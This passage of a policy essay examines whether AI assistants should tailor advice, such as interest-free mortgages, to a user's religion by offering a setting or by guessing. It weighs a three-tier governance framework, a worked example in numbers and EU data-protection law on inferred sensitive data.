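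Public consultation is more useful for choosing procedures than for choosing norms. People who will never agree about charging interest might still agree that an assistant should ask before assuming anything about their religion. OpenAI could test this directly in its consultation on the new version of its rulebook. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

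### Bounds set by society, providers and users

Kirk and colleagues proposed a more general division of these powers into three tiers, each constrained by the one before it.

Society sets the first tier through national or international law. No provider or user can remove these restrictions, such as a ban on producing child sexual abuse material. Providers set the second tier, which adds restrictions or requirements that suit their product and values. One company might forbid its assistant to express political opinions, while another might allow it. Users set the third tier with their own preferences, which the assistant adapts to as far as the first two tiers permit.

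In the mortgage example, the law would require honest information about costs, the provider would decide whether the assistant may act on guesses about religion, and the user would decide whether to avoid interest. This fits the earlier conclusion that the user's own commitments are the best reason for tailoring. A community has no tier of its own in the framework, so it influences the answer only through laws, providers such as an Islamic bank, or its members' choices.

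The framework helps less when people disagree about which tier a question belongs to. Whether an assistant may describe same-sex relationships as normal is left to users in some countries and governed by criminal law in others. If "society" means whichever government is in charge, that government can assign any question to the first tier and leave nothing to the other two. International human rights law could limit what states assign to the first tier, but companies that want to operate in a country often have to follow its laws before they can contest them on human rights grounds.

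The framework also doesn't specify how a preference gets into the third tier. The same bounds would apply to a preference the user typed and one the model inferred, but only the typed one is clearly the user's choice.

### Settings or guesses

The simplest way to keep guesses out of the third tier is to give users a setting where they can enter the norms they want the assistant to follow. The assistant would use the general default for anyone who enters none. Under the Model Spec, such a setting is an explicit instruction and can change a user-level default.

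Many people never open the settings, which is a weakness of relying on them. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 30 avoid interest. Of those 30, 12 make the Ramadan remark, as do eight other Muslims and nine or ten people who aren't Muslim. Suppose 10% of the 30, or three people, would change the setting.

| | Users who avoid interest and get tailored advice | Other users who get it by mistake |
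|---|---|---|
| Setting | 3 | 0 |
| Guess from the Ramadan remark | 12 | 17 or 18 |

The guess reaches four times as many of its intended users as the setting does, but most of the people it reaches are not intended users. With the original mortgage values (+1 for a good fit, −4 for a bad one), the setting scores +3 and the guess about −58. With an observant user's values (+4 and −1), the setting scores +12 and the guess about +30. A developer who thinks that leading a believer into paying interest is the worse mistake could therefore reasonably object that settings leave most believers without help.

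Settings best serve confident users with stable views, who are also the most likely to correct a bad answer. Some people who never change a setting are content with the default, but others don't know that the setting exists, use a borrowed phone or find menus difficult. A recent convert may not know enough about Islamic finance to ask for it, and the 19-year-old on the family laptop can't safely choose anything his parents would notice. He might even have to switch on a religious setting to avoid suspicion.

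The assistant can offer the choice when it becomes relevant. For example, it could show anyone who asks about a mortgage one line saying that interest-free options are available, with a way to keep or hide them in future. Users then don't have to look for a setting, and the assistant doesn't have to guess who wants these options. As with a question about interest, the wording should mention the practice but not the religion.

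### European law on inferred religion

In the European Union, it is already legally risky for a company to silently infer a user's religion. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals religious beliefs, and data on matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Exceptions include cases where people have given explicit consent or have manifestly made the data public. A private conversation with a chatbot is hardly public, so explicit consent is the more promising exception.

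In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU established in case C-184/20 that the prohibition extends to conclusions drawn from ordinary data. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests and published parts of the declarations online. One director refused to file his. The court ruled that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation, and that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.

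Two later rulings make it harder to avoid the prohibition by arguing that the information may be inaccurate. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data from other websites, the court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. In a 2024 case about online orders from a German pharmacy, the court held that the orders were health data even though the medicines might have been for someone else.

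The note "Probably Muslim" in a memory file looks clearly covered by these rulings. It concerns religion and is linked to an identifiable person, and it would be covered even if it were false. The Ramadan remark itself may be covered too. That would be a very broad result, because chatbots process millions of messages from which someone could deduce a religion. The court's cases involved a public register, websites and a pharmacy, and a regulator could reasonably treat answering a message differently from building a profile from it.

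Even a setting called "Show interest-free finance" could indirectly reveal a user's religion. But the user can read what the company will do with the choice, then give explicit consent when switching the setting on. Users can't give specific consent to a guess they don't know about. The law therefore favors settings and questions over silent inference, as did the earlier calculations.

The EU's AI Act goes further on biometric data, banning systems that use it to sort individuals by religion, race, political opinions or sexual orientation. A voice assistant may transcribe what a user says about Ramadan, but it may not deduce from the sound of the user's voice that they are Muslim.

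A European Commission draft that leaked in November 2025 would have narrowed Article 9, limiting most of its protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive attribute. This would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. A guess that a user is Muslim, based on recipes and a name, might have lost protection, although the user's own statement "I am a Muslim" would have kept it. The Commission left this change out of the Digital Omnibus, the proposal it published later that month.

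The published proposal instead contained a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems during their development or operation. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from influencing the system's output. The exception would help a developer whose training data happens to mention people's religions, but not one that wants to use a person's religion to choose an answer, since keeping such data out of the answers is one of the conditions. A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and they can amend it first.
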